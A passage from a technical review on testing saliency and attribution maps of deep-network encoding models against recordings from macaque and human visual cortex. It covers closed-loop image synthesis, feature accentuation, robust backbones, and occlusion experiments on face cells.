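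Across more general patterns of change, the intended effect was typically 2.7σ, about 2.6 times the unintended one. The ratio rose to 4.9 when the team averaged the responses over photographs before calculating it, because the unintended changes went in different directions and partly cancelled. The team also designed eleven sets of altered images so that the response changes at six sites would form the MIT logo, which was recognisable in the recordings.

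These experiments bear on attribution more directly than a most exciting image does. Gaziv and colleagues found each alteration by following the model's gradient with respect to the pixels, the same gradient that saliency maps display. The alterations worked in the monkeys, which suggests that these gradients carry real information about IT sites. But people could barely see the alterations, so a site's firing can change greatly while the recognisable content of the picture stays the same. A heatmap can therefore be wrong even when it highlights a sensible-looking object. The model also predicted that no single fixed alteration would work for every photograph, so a gradient map for one photograph may be a poor guide to the next.

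The model overestimated both the size and the precision of the effects. This may be because ResNet50 is an inaccurate model of the monkey's visual system. To see how much of the problem could come from fitting alone, the team replaced the monkey with units from the network itself, so the backbone was correct by construction. Even with as many fitting images as a large photograph collection provides, the ratio of intended to unintended effects was five times lower than predicted. Errors in the readout can therefore make a model's gradients misleading even when its features are exactly right. Since the size of this error may vary between models, experimenters can also use closed-loop tests to compare models that predict responses to photographs equally well.

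### Neurons that guide the synthesis themselves

An experimenter can also search for images that excite a neuron without fitting a model to that neuron. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) uses an image generator that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The monkey views 25 to 40 pictures, and each is scored by the neuron's firing rate. A search algorithm then proposes new codes close to those that scored well, and the cycle repeats. The method uses no fitted readout, so readout errors cannot affect the result.

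The pictures still depend on the generator, so Wang and Ponce ran two generators in parallel for each neuron or site. DeePSim makes texture-like patterns that rarely contain whole objects, while BigGAN makes realistic pictures centred on an object. The table shows how often each search succeeded in 154 paired sessions with two monkeys.

| Area | Texture-like images (DeePSim) | Object-like images (BigGAN) |
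|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

A search counted as successful if two consecutive rounds produced a significantly higher response than the first two. With dozens of rounds per search, some searches could have met this criterion by chance, but none of the 10 in V1 did, which suggests that chance played a small part.

An experimenter who had only BigGAN might have concluded that synthesis does not work in V1, when the problem was an unsuitable generator. Responses to the first images were also misleading. In all three areas, BigGAN's first images evoked stronger responses than DeePSim's, but in V1 and V4 DeePSim's textures soon overtook them. In posterior IT, the two searches ended with about equal responses. One IT site led DeePSim to a brown curved surface and BigGAN to a bird-like animal on grass, and it responded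 about equally to both. Someone who saw only the BigGAN image could easily have called it a bird site. Wang and Ponce think that the site responds to a curved edge, which appears in the bird's neck.

To check whether such pairs share a local feature, they made a kind of attribution map from the recordings. They divided each image into a 13-by-13 grid and measured how well AlexNet's features at each position predicted the recorded responses across all the images in a search. Maps from the two searches for the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for maps from different sites. The difference is statistically clear but small, and it may partly reflect the position of the site's receptive field, which is the same in both searches whatever features the images contain.

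In the same experiment on image classifiers, units at every layer, including the last, responded more strongly to textures than to objects, unlike IT neurons. An encoding model of IT built on such a network could inherit this preference, and its most exciting images would then look more like textures than they need to in order to excite the neuron. In posterior IT, textures also produced the stronger response from 50 to 90 milliseconds after image onset, but objects did from 110 milliseconds onwards. A model that predicts one spike count for the whole response would average over this change.

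DeePSim and BigGAN both learned from photographs, so the method builds in assumptions about images. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, which describes earlier neuron-guided experiments, explains that the texture generator learned to reconstruct photographs from activity in a late layer of a classifier. The generator can still produce a huge range of contours, colours and textures that resemble no particular object. Gradient-based synthesis also makes assumptions, such as the fixed spatial-frequency content that Karantzas and colleagues imposed on their V4 images.

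Wang and Ponce's results support the general claim that synthetic patterns can drive V4 and IT neurons strongly, and that texture-like patterns are often enough. They don't confirm any particular image from Willeke and colleagues, because nobody ran both methods on the same cells. Doing so would be valuable because the two methods are unlikely to have the same errors.

### A sufficient stimulus

A successful closed-loop test establishes a sufficient stimulus, an image that makes this neuron fire strongly under the conditions of the experiment. It does not establish that the image is the best possible one. Wang and Ponce looked into this by starting from the end point of a BigGAN search, $z^*$, and recording

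$$r(\alpha)=f\bigl(G(z^*+\alpha v)\bigr),$$

where $G$ is the generator, $v$ is one direction in the space of codes and $\alpha$ is the distance moved. If the search has reached a peak, the response should fall on both sides. After successful searches, 178 of the 342 directions with a clear effect on the response gave such a bell-shaped curve. After unsuccessful ones, it was 26 of 103, and more of the curves sloped in one direction, as they would if the search had stopped partway up a hill. Even a bell-shaped curve shows only a local peak among the images that one generator can make.

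Images other than the most exciting one can also be sufficient to drive a neuron. For mouse V1, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports closed-loop tests of a varied set of images that were all supposed to excite the same neuron. As controls, the researchers altered the most exciting image in random directions, keeping every control closer to it, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images. The controls evoked only 55% of the response that the varied images did, so pixel similarity to the most exciting image is a poor predictor of which other images will drive a neuron.

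A model can generate an image that strongly drives a neuron and still give a wrong heatmap for another image. For example, a neuron might respond to either of two features, with $r=\max(a,b)$, where $a$ measures how strongly the image contains a curve and $b$ how strongly it contains a red patch, both from 0 to 1. An image of a curve alone produces the maximum response of 1. A wrong model, $r=a$, would produce the same image and pass the closed-loop test. In a photograph with $a=0.3$ and $b=0.9$, the neuron's response of 0.9 comes from the red patch, and covering the curve would not change it. The wrong model would still attribute the response entirely to the curve.

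Controlling several sites independently, as in the V4 and IT experiments, rules out more wrong models than a single image that excites a neuron does, but it doesn't measure how much each region of an unaltered photograph contributed to the response. To check a region's occlusion score in the animal, an experimenter would have to show the photograph with and without that region and record the neuron's response to both.

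## Encoding models that predict equally well but control neurons unequally

Held-out correlation is little help in choosing which encoding model to explain. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which hundreds of networks predict responses in high-level visual cortex with correlations within 0.1 of each other, despite large differences in architecture and training.

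Prince and colleagues compared two models by their parametric control, meaning how well images made with each model move a real neuron's firing to a series of chosen levels. A most exciting image tests a model's prediction at one extreme, while parametric control also tests whether the response rises and falls as predicted when an ordinary photograph changes gradually.

### Feature accentuation

The images came from feature accentuation, which Hamblin, Fel and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Feature Accentuation* to explain image classifiers. It is activation maximisation that starts from a photograph instead of noise. Heatmaps show which parts of a photograph a unit responds to, but not what it responds to in those parts. A unit's most exciting image shows what it responds to, but may look nothing like the photograph being explained. Feature accentuation alters the photograph to make whatever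 excites the unit more pronounced.

If $x_0$ is the original photograph (the seed) and $x$ the altered version, the search maximises

$$f(\tau(x))-\lambda\,\lVert f_\ell(\tau(x))-f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\rVert ,$$

where $f$ is the unit's activation, $f_\ell$ is the list of activations at some layer $\ell$ of the network, and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise. The first term raises the response. The second keeps the altered image close to the seed, as measured at layer $\ell$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each step averages over 16 random crops, so a change that works only at one exact alignment gains little. The search also adjusts the image's spatial frequencies instead of its individual pixels, which makes fine-grained noise easier to keep out.

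The result depends heavily on the layer at which closeness is measured. When Hamblin and colleagues measured it in pixels, the search spread faint patterns over the whole image. At a very deep layer, the search filled the image with hallucinated objects. Early layers worked best because the search then mostly strengthened details already in the photograph.

The team also compared the network's intermediate activations for different kinds of image. Conventional most exciting images excite a unit through activations quite unlike those that photographs produce. Accentuated images produced activations much like those for photographs of the same class, so they are better evidence of how the network processes photographs.

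But how much accentuation changes a region does not measure how much that region contributed to the original response. Hamblin and colleagues accentuated the "school bus" output on a photograph of an iguana, which strongly inhibits that output. The iguana changed a great deal, which could be misread as a sign that the network detects something bus-like in the animal. Conversely, a photograph that already shows the feature perfectly would hardly change. The team therefore recommends combining the method with a heatmap.

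For an encoding model, $f$ is the neuron's predicted response, which is $w^\top\phi(x)$ for a linear readout. The direction of $w$ in the backbone's feature space is the neuron's encoding axis. If the fitted weights reflect the neuron's own tuning, moving an image along this axis should raise the neuron's firing, and moving it the other way should lower it.

### Two versions of ResNet50 in the same monkeys

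Prince and colleagues recorded from two macaques' face patches, which are regions of IT that respond strongly to faces. For each site, they fitted one encoding model on a standard ResNet50 and one on a robust ResNet50, using responses to 800 photographs. At many sites, the two models predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well. The team kept the five most reliable sites and chose ten seed photographs. From each seed, each model generated 11 images that it predicted would suppress, maintain or enhance a site's response. The monkey saw these images the next day.

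The table gives the average correlation between intended and recorded responses, with the standard deviation across the five sites.

| | Robust ResNet50 | Standard ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 (0.055) | 0.470 (0.116) |
| Second monkey | 0.711 (0.123) | 0.308 (0.189) |

Without noise, the correlation would not depend on the size of the changes, and would be 1 even if every image moved a site by exactly half the intended amount. With noise, weaker modulation gives a lower correlation. If the recorded change is a fixed fraction of the intended change plus noise, and the noise is equally large for both models, then the modulation is proportional to $r/\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Under these assumptions, the standard model's images moved the sites about a third as far as the robust model's images in both monkeys. This estimate is rough, because the standard model's images may instead have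 worked for some seeds and failed for others.

The robust model's accentuated images emphasised the contours of whole faces, while the standard model's mostly changed local texture, such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues describe this difference as a qualitative impression. It comes from sites in face patches, where one would expect a preference for face contours.

A possible objection is that feature accentuation simply works better on robust networks. Hamblin and colleagues note that earlier attempts to alter photographs in this way produced convincing images only with robust networks or a separate image generator. They designed their method to remove that restriction, but it may not have done so entirely. If so, the standard model could have the right features and still generate poor images.

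Controversial stimuli partly answer this objection. These are images for which one model predicts strong firing and the other predicts suppression, so a single recording is evidence against at least one of them. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reports that images the standard model scored high and the robust model scored low reduced firing, and images with the opposite predictions increased it. Wang, a member of the same team, infers that the two models share the features that matter for predicting responses to photographs, while the features unique to the standard model are more often spurious.

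Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, extends the comparison from two networks to ten, using about 1,000 photographs and recordings from V3 (an area between V1 and V4), V4 and anterior IT in five macaques. The networks included AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers, some of them robust. Except for AlexNet, most predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The robust ResNet and the robust transformer consistently moved neurons' responses in the intended way, with correlations above 0.8 for certain recording channels. That figure covers only the better channels, so it is not comparable with the averages in the table. The transformer result makes it less likely that the difference in control is peculiar to ResNet50. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), a later account by the same group,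 describes target levels far beyond the neurons' normal response range.

### Models of human cortex that disagree about small changes

Researchers can look for the same kind of disagreement without new recordings by checking whether an image change that alters one model's predictions also alters another's. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, did this with models of human fMRI responses. They fitted readouts on 14 pretrained networks and several robust ResNet50s to data from four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. The models predicted responses in the face area, the place area and the extrastriate body area.

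For each photograph $x$ and each voxel (a small volume of brain tissue), they searched for the small change $\delta$ that altered the predicted response most:

$$s=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\bigl|f(x)-f(x+\delta)\bigr| .$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ was 5 for most tests, chosen after a pilot experiment suggested that people could not see changes of that size. The models were almost equally accurate on new photographs, but their sensitivities $s$ varied widely. In one example, a face produced a high predicted response in the face area, as it should, but an almost invisible change to the image moved the prediction to the opposite end of the range. Shuffled noise of the same strength had little effect. All the standard models were highly sensitive even at $\varepsilon=1$, while the robust models were much more stable.

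A change that strongly altered one standard model's prediction usually had little effect on the others' predictions, and different standard models were most sensitive to almost unrelated directions in pixel space. Two standard models can therefore predict responses in the face area about equally well and still give almost unrelated gradient maps.

Image changes made with robust models transferred better, particularly to other robust models. They also had to be larger to have the same effect on the prediction, which made them visible and often meaningful. Images meant to activate the face area became more face-like, and in images meant to activate the place area, people turned into background. Changes made with a standard model produced the same effect but were too small to see.

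McNeal and Ratan Murty treat sensitivity to invisible changes as a flaw because, they argue, brain responses are robust to small, irrelevant changes. That is plausible for an fMRI voxel, which averages over many cells, but less certain for single neurons or small groups of them. Gaziv and colleagues strongly changed the firing of IT sites with alterations that people could barely see. Low sensitivity also doesn't show that a model is good, since a model that predicts the same response to every image has a sensitivity of zero. The lack of transfer is the stronger finding because it needs no assumption about the brain. If two models' gradients point in unrelated directions, they cannot both match the cortex's gradient. McNeal and Ratan Murty have not yet shown their altered images to anyone in a scanner.

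Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, ran the opposite test, looking for large image changes that leave a model's predictions almost unchanged. They fitted 1,280 models of human V1 and V4, one for each combination of 80 backbones, eight people and two areas, and sorted the backbones into 15 families by architecture. Starting from noise, they synthesised metamers of a chosen photograph, which are images for which every model in one family predicted almost the same response as for the photograph. Many of these metamers looked quite different from the photograph and from the metamers made with other families.

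The team measured transfer on a scale where 0 means a model predicts identical responses to the metamer and the photograph, and −1 means the predictions differ as much as they do for two unrelated photographs. The average was −0.087 for models in the family that had made the metamer, which is close to 0 by design, and −0.413 for models in other families. The pattern of transfer between families was similar no matter whose brain data the evaluating models were trained on, with an average correlation of 0.872 between people. The disagreements therefore seem to come mostly from the backbones and not from noise in one person's data.

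Transfer also depended on direction. A metamer made with family A could preserve family B's predictions better than the reverse, and most of this asymmetry came from general tendencies of each family, not from particular pairs. If A is sensitive to everything B is sensitive to and more, A's metamers will preserve B's predictions, but B's metamers will not preserve A's. A one-way test of agreement between two encoding models can therefore be misleading.

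### How a good predictor can be a poor controller

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains the monkey results with the mathematics of linear regression. A model predicts the neuron's response to a photograph by computing $w^\top x$, where $x$ now stands for the photograph's features. An experimenter controls the neuron by changing the features along $w$. If a feature barely varies across photographs, its weight has almost no effect on prediction accuracy but still has its full effect on the direction of $w$.

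A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Take two independent features with an average of 0 and variances of 1 and 0.01, and a neuron whose response is simply the first feature, $r=x_1$. Suppose the fitted model gives both features a weight of 1, so $\hat r=x_1+x_2$. The prediction error is $x_2$, so the share of variance explained is

$$R^2=1-\frac{0.01}{1}=0.99 .$$

Moving the features one unit along the fitted weights raises each by $1/\sqrt2=0.71$. The model predicts a rise of 1.41 in the neuron's response, but the response rises by only 0.71 because it doesn't depend on the second feature.

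A gradient map in this feature space gives both features a score of 1. These scores are correct for the model, whose output changes equally with each feature, but the neuron's scores should be 1 and 0. The error is in the fitted weights, so a better attribution method would not help. Testing the model on held-out photographs would not help either, because it looks nearly perfect on them.

The effect grows with the number of unused features. If the second feature is replaced with 100 independent ones that each have a variance of 0.0001 and a weight of 1, $R^2$ is still 0.99. But a unit step along the weights now has a predicted effect of 10.05 and an actual effect of 0.10, because nearly all of the step goes into features that don't affect the neuron.

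Such weights can arise because noisy recordings barely constrain them. In ordinary least squares, with $N$ images, noise of standard deviation $\sigma_\varepsilon$ and independent features, the typical error of a weight is $\sigma_\varepsilon/\sqrt{Nv}$, where $v$ is the feature's variance. The error is ten times larger for a variance of 0.01 than for 1. In photographs, fine detail (high spatial frequencies) contributes little variance, so Wang, Prince and colleagues expect the weights on fine detail to be the least reliable. This fits their observation that models which control neurons badly tend to add fine-grained patterns with little effect on the cells.

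The theory also explains why some models that could not drive neurons with their own images still predicted which of the other models' images would succeed. In the two-feature example, a better model would raise only the first feature. If it raises that feature by one unit, the faulty model correctly predicts a rise of 1 in the neuron's response, because its wrong weight applies to the second feature, which did not change. A model's accuracy on images made by other models is therefore no evidence that its own gradient is correct.

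Ridge regression, which Prince and colleagues used, should reduce the problem. When features are independent, it multiplies each least-squares weight by $Nv/(Nv+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is now the ridge penalty. With 800 images and a penalty of 8, the strong feature keeps 99% of its weight and the weak one keeps half. However, the weak feature hardly affects prediction accuracy, so accuracy gives little reason to choose a larger penalty.

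The penalty also does not limit how far a small pixel change can move a feature. In a standard network, an almost invisible change might move a weak feature 50 times as far as a strong one. A weight of 0.1 on the weak feature would then contribute five times as much to the predicted change as a weight of 1 on the strong feature. This probably explains part of the advantage of robust backbones, because robust training discourages a network from using features that small pixel changes move so easily. The linear theory leaves out this step from pixels to features and assumes that neurons are tuned mainly to variation that is common in photographs. Wang, Prince and colleagues use the theory to make testable predictions about which weights will be least reliable for a given number of images, number of features and level of noise.

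Ridge regression can also cause an error that parametric control does not detect. Suppose two features, such as the presence of eyes and of a mouth, each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.98 across photographs, and the neuron responds only to eyes. A model that gives each feature a weight of 0.5 explains 99% of the variance, and the penalty is smaller for it than for the correct weights of 1 and 0, because its squared weights add up to 0.5 instead of 1. A unit step in the direction of the model's weights raises each feature by 0.71. The model predicts that the response will rise by 0.71, and it does. Control is therefore perfect, but the gradient map attributes as much of the response to the mouth as to the eyes.

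Good parametric control is therefore evidence that a model's encoding axis is effective as a whole, but it does not confirm the credit given to each feature along that axis. To expose the error in this example, the experimenter would have to change the eyes without changing the mouth. The model would then predict half the neuron's actual response.

### How far to trust robust backbones

The monkey experiments give a good reason to prefer robust backbones for attribution. Accentuation follows the gradient that a saliency map displays, so if one model's images change the neuron's response as intended and another's do not, the first model's gradients are more likely to describe the neuron accurately. The two models compared share an architecture, so their training is a likely cause of the difference. The evidence is fairly narrow, since the published averages come from five selected sites in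 each of two monkeys.

Robust networks may still share few of the brain's preferences outside their training conditions. Prince and colleagues tested a robust network against a standard one, but Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four robust classifiers against each other: two convolutional networks and two transformers. They used the image generator BigGAN to make 1,008 controversial images, each of which two classifiers confidently assigned to different categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each image.

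On the images designed to set it against another model, each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. The four classifiers' average of about 50% follows from the design, because every choice agrees with one classifier in the pair and contradicts the other. The design did not prevent one classifier from doing clearly better than its rivals, but none did. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier that matched human judgement would have agreed with people about 86% of the time.

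Images aimed at a particular model are a severe test of that model, so the team also evaluated 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the images. On average, these classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust classifiers did not agree measurably more often with participants than less robust ones did.

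Reznik and colleagues explain this by noting that robust training keeps a network's output stable within a small neighbourhood of each training photograph, but does not directly constrain its output for images further away. Feature accentuation starts from a photograph and usually stays fairly close to it, so the monkey experiments tested robust models roughly where their training should help most. A most exciting image made from noise is much further from any photograph, as are many of the artificial stimuli that experimenters use to measure tuning.

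The study has limited bearing on encoding models because it compares a classifier's final decision with human choices. An encoding model does not use that decision, so it could predict a neuron well even if the classifier's category boundaries are wrong. The study also included no standard networks, so it gives no reason to prefer them. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work, which used small images of digits and objects, in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it and a standard network disagreed. This result is consistent with the recordings from IT.

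The same earlier work suggests a harder test for encoding models. Images synthesised to make two robust networks disagree were often unrecognisable to people, which revealed errors that a comparison with a standard network had not. An experimenter could fit two robust backbones to the same IT site, synthesise images on which their predictions conflict, and record the site's responses. If neither model predicted those responses, a heatmap from either could still be wrong about the neuron, even if each model had controlled it well with its own synthesised images.

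## Attribution maps computed on model neurons

Researchers have fitted many encoding models to macaque neurons but have seldom computed attribution maps on those models. The most detailed example is a narrow study, *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (Lappe, Bognár and colleagues, 2024). Some cells in macaque IT respond more to bodies than to objects on average, yet a few objects excite them strongly. Lappe and colleagues used attribution to look for the parts of those objects that excite the cells.

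### Matching an object to a body

The team recorded multi-unit activity from two monkeys, in and around two body patches (regions that respond selectively to bodies). The monkeys first viewed each of 475 images of a computer-generated macaque in various poses eight times. For each site, the team fitted a single-position readout on a robust ResNet50, using only these images and their silhouettes. They then ran 6,857 pictures of objects through the models. In a second phase, they showed the monkeys the objects with the highest and lowest predicted responses for each site, plus an object that shared features with the site's best body image.

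Predicted and recorded responses to objects correlated significantly at 93.7% of sites in the posterior patch and 95.3% in the anterior one. The models had learned only from bodies, so some of the same features probably drive the responses to both. (Choosing objects with extreme predictions does make a correlation easier to detect.)

To explain a site's response to an object, the method first finds a body image that excites the model for similar reasons. Let $w_i$ be the readout weight of feature $i$, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the feature's activations for the object and the body. With $u_i=w_ia_i$ and $v_i=w_ib_i$, the similarity of the two images for this site is

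$$s=\sum_i\beta_i,\qquad \beta_i=\frac{u_iv_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

An ordinary gradient map adds up the pixel gradients of all the features, each multiplied by $w_i$. Lappe and colleagues smooth each feature's gradient, rescale it to length 1 and multiply it by $\beta_i$ instead of $w_i$. They do this for both images, which gives two maps that emphasise shared features. Since the activations are never negative, the length of each map cannot exceed $s$, so badly matched images produce faint maps.

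Suppose a site has weights of 2, 1 and −1 on three features: a long thin part, a round outline and a fine texture. The object has the first and third features, each with an activation of 1, and the body has all three. Then $\beta$ is (0.73, 0, 0.18). The round outline gets zero because the object lacks it, whereas an ordinary gradient would still give it a weight of 1. The texture lowers the predicted response, but its weight in $\beta$ is positive because the formula squares $w_i$. For neurons with a suppressing feature, like many of those that Karantzas and colleagues describe, such a map could make the suppressing feature look like a reason for the response.

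### Clearer maps and the evidence for them

Most of the published maps highlight body parts, such as limbs, tails, heads and torsos, and object parts that look somewhat like them. For some sites, the maps instead pair stubby objects with crouching poses. In one case, the maps for two sites highlight different regions of the same object, one matching a leg and the other a torso. The published examples include only sites where the model predicted responses to objects fairly well (a correlation above 0.4), and they were chosen to cover a wide range of features, so they don't indicate how common each kind of preference is.

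Maps of single images were less informative. *Predictive Features in Deep Neural Network Models of Macaque Body Patch Selectivity* (Lappe, Bognár and colleagues, 2024), a related conference abstract, reports that gradient maps of body images were hard to interpret and showed no clear preference for particular body parts. Poor model fit is not an obvious explanation, since the models' noise-corrected correlations averaged 0.94 in the posterior patch and 0.80 in the anterior one. Joint maps of an object and a body highlighted visually similar features in both.

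That improvement in clarity is weak evidence of accuracy. The joint method starts from a matched pair of images and keeps what they share, so we would expect the results to look alike. If a site responds to a diffuse mixture of features, the messy map may be more faithful.

Lappe and colleagues tested their method on six artificial neurons, which they built on the same backbone by choosing readout weights that favour one category of image. The maps marked features common to that category. The weights were known exactly, but the correct pixels were not, so the team judged the maps by eye. They also replaced the plain gradient with integrated gradients and got almost indistinguishable maps. Both versions use the same model, matched images and $\beta$, so they would share most errors.

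In the recordings, most of the chosen objects excited their sites more than the average object or body did. This supports the choice of objects but does not test which part of each object mattered. Lappe and colleagues suggest showing the monkey the highlighted fragments in future work.

### Integrated gradients on models of human cortex

*BOLDREAMS* (Hussain and Uludag, 2025) applied integrated gradients to models of human fMRI responses to photographs. Hussain and Uludag consider the features revealed by their attribution maps and most exciting images to be biologically plausible. Plausibility is a weak test, because researchers already expect certain features in each area. The models' accuracy also gave little basis for choosing among them, since it changed very little with the percentage of each layer's filters available to the readout.

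Their version of integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path but does not multiply the result by each pixel's difference from the baseline. Lappe and colleagues also omit this multiplication, because it can make a map look too much like the input image. Without it, the scores are average sensitivities and no longer add up to the response. For the centre–surround cell with a response of 0.667, the usual scores are 0.820 and −0.153, and the scores without the multiplication are 0.410 and −0.153.

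Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, compared their maps with something measured separately. They combined the usual integrated-gradients scores from many images into one map. If $g_{ij}$ is the score of pixel $j$ for image $i$ and $y_i$ is the recorded response, the combined score is

$$h_j=\frac{\mathbb{E}_i\bigl[g_{ij}\,(y_i-\mu_y)\bigr]}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_y},$$

where $\mu_y$ is the mean recorded response, and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the predicted and recorded responses. A pixel scores highly if its contribution tends to be large when the recorded response is large. Because integrated gradients has the completeness property, the scores for all pixels add up to the model's correlation with the recordings.

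For four places in one person's V1, the maps were consistent with receptive fields from a conventional mapping experiment. This is a known-answer test, but it is small, relies on visual comparison, and tests only location. As with the complex cell, averaging over images can produce a good outline of the receptive field even if the map for any one photograph is poor.

### Measuring a map in the animal

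Physiologists don't need a model to map which parts of a photograph affect a neuron's response. Touryan and Mazer (2015), in *Linear and non-linear properties of feature selectivity in V4 neurons*, used a technique called Bubbles on 91 V4 neurons in two monkeys. For each neuron, they picked the two to six photographs out of 100 that excited it most. They showed these photographs behind an opaque mask with 20 soft-edged holes in random places, which left about 32% of the image visible. Averaging the masks, each weighted by the response it produced, gives a map of the regions that raise or lower the neuron's firing. The attribution method RISE does much the same calculation on a network.

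The method found at least one significant region for 89 neurons. On average, these regions covered less than 6% of the image. When the holes happened to match them well, neurons fired at 62 spikes per second, compared with 75 for the whole photograph. This suggests that a small part of each photograph accounts for most of the response, though the result may be slightly exaggerated because the method derived the regions from the same responses.

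Touryan and Mazer also tried to predict the maps from each neuron's tuning to gratings. They filtered each photograph to keep the orientations and spatial frequencies that the neuron preferred, then marked enough of the strongest remaining pixels to match the measured map's total area. The predicted and measured exciting regions overlapped by 24% on average, and the suppressing regions by 16%. Randomly placed regions of this size would overlap by roughly 5%. One neuron responded to nearly perpendicular orientations in two photographs, although it had shown little orientation tuning when tested with gratings.

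This is probably the closest precedent for testing attribution on a macaque encoding model, but the predictions came from a simple filter, not from a heatmap of a fitted network. The overlap also doesn't separate errors in the model from errors in turning the model into a map.

The results also make the receptive field less reliable as a known answer. In 73 of the 91 neurons, some exciting regions lay outside the receptive field mapped with flashed bars, so a heatmap with high scores outside that field could be correct.

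### Which parts of a face matter

Face-selective cells in IT are useful for testing attribution because a face has parts that an experimenter can cover, move or swap. Issa and DiCarlo (2012), in *Precedence of the Eye Region in Neural Processing of Faces*, studied the posterior face patch in two monkeys. They showed fragments of a picture of a monkey's face, one at a time, through a soft-edged window that changed position every 47 milliseconds. They also covered the face with grey bars at five heights and five horizontal positions, and built faces from different combinations of parts.

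Nearly all the face-selective cells responded mainly to a single eye within a face outline, on the side of the face opposite the recorded hemisphere. An outline containing only an eye drove the cells nearly as well as a full face, even with the eye in the wrong place. The nose, mouth and other eye contributed little to the earliest spikes but more to later ones. A correct heatmap for the first 40 milliseconds of the response would therefore differ from one for the whole response. The follow-up tests all used the same monkey's face, so they provide less evidence about how the map changes from one face to another.

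Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, recorded from 371 IT sites in eight monkeys, using photographs of objects in which people see a face and of similar objects that do not look like faces. For 34 of the illusory faces, they showed each quarter of the picture alone and measured how well the face-selective sites distinguished it from the same quarter of the matching object. The "eye" quarters together preserved 75% of the selectivity for the full picture in central IT and 78% in anterior IT. The other quarters preserved 43% in central IT and no more than 15% in anterior IT. In people's ratings of how easily they could see a face, the eye quarters preserved only 15.5% of the difference. A heatmap that highlights the whole illusory face may therefore misrepresent what the cells respond to, even if it looks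 right to a person.

The same team fitted encoding models using only objects without real or illusory faces. These models predicted how strongly each site would prefer illusory faces, with correlations of 0.71 in central IT and 0.76 in anterior IT. Heatmaps from models this accurate should have most of their positive scores in the eye quarters, and the isolated-quarter recordings can test this.

Swapping parts between images avoids the unnatural look of a covered or cut-up picture. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* describes realistic macaque images in which the researchers swapped the eyes, mouth, head and body between individuals. Neurons in two anterior face patches responded mostly to local features and showed little selectivity for combinations. Attribution works best when parts interact weakly, so this result favours it.

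Receptive fields in face patches also depend on the parts of the face. Jagadeesh, Najafian and colleagues (2024) found in *Spatially-specific feature tuning drives response properties of macaque IT cortex* that the receptive fields of face-selective sites seemed to shift vertically when the faces were upside down, and that the positions of the eyes and mouth explained the shift. *Spatiofeatural receptive field modeling of primate IT cortex neurons* (Jagadeesh, Najafian and colleagues, 2025), which presents a later model of IT, reports that some sites prefer eyes in the upper visual field and mouths in the lower. A tester therefore cannot use one fixed receptive-field outline as the correct answer for every image.

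### Covered faces that still drive face cells

In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020) found that covering a face often does not remove its effect on a face cell. They recorded from face patches in two monkeys while shifting large photographs so that different parts of the scene fell on the cells' receptive fields. The cells responded most to faces, but those in the middle face patch also responded more to places where an object, mask or paper bag hid a face than to the rest of the scene. These responses began about 30 to 40 milliseconds later than responses to visible faces.

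The body seems to provide the cue, because an ordinary object evoked a stronger response when placed above a body than elsewhere in the same picture. Adding a body below a visible face did not change the response, perhaps because it was already at its maximum.

Suppose a cell's response is 1 to a face, with or without a body, 0.4 to a body with the face covered, and 0 with both covered. Occlusion gives the face a score of 0.6 and the body a score of 0, while Shapley values give them 0.8 and 0.2. It would be wrong to conclude from the occlusion score that the body has no influence on the cell, because the cell responds to the body when the face is covered.

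When part of an object is covered, the effect on IT cells can also depend on the animal's task. Nielsen, Logothetis and Rainer (2006), in *Dissociation Between Local Field Potentials and Spiking Activity*, first determined which parts monkeys relied on to tell objects apart, then covered parts while recording. The cells preferentially represented the parts the monkeys relied on. A map measured in a monkey trained to tell objects apart might therefore differ from one measured in a monkey that only looks at a dot.

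### No direct benchmark so far

No published benchmark appears to score several attribution methods on a fitted model of macaque neurons against the effects of masking in those same neurons. The nearest comparison uses networks that infer a person's mental state from fMRI data, the reverse of an encoding model. *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022) reports that maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM were more similar to group maps of brain activity than those from other methods. Similarity to an activity map is a doubtful standard, though, because a region can be active without the network using it. Guided backpropagation's good result is another reason for caution, because the method failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights.

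### How a direct test could work

Existing techniques would be enough for a direct test on single V4 neurons. One possible design is as follows.

1. **Choose the neurons.** Record responses to photographs, fit the model, and keep neurons for which synthetic images at several predicted levels move the firing as intended. Set the criterion in advance.
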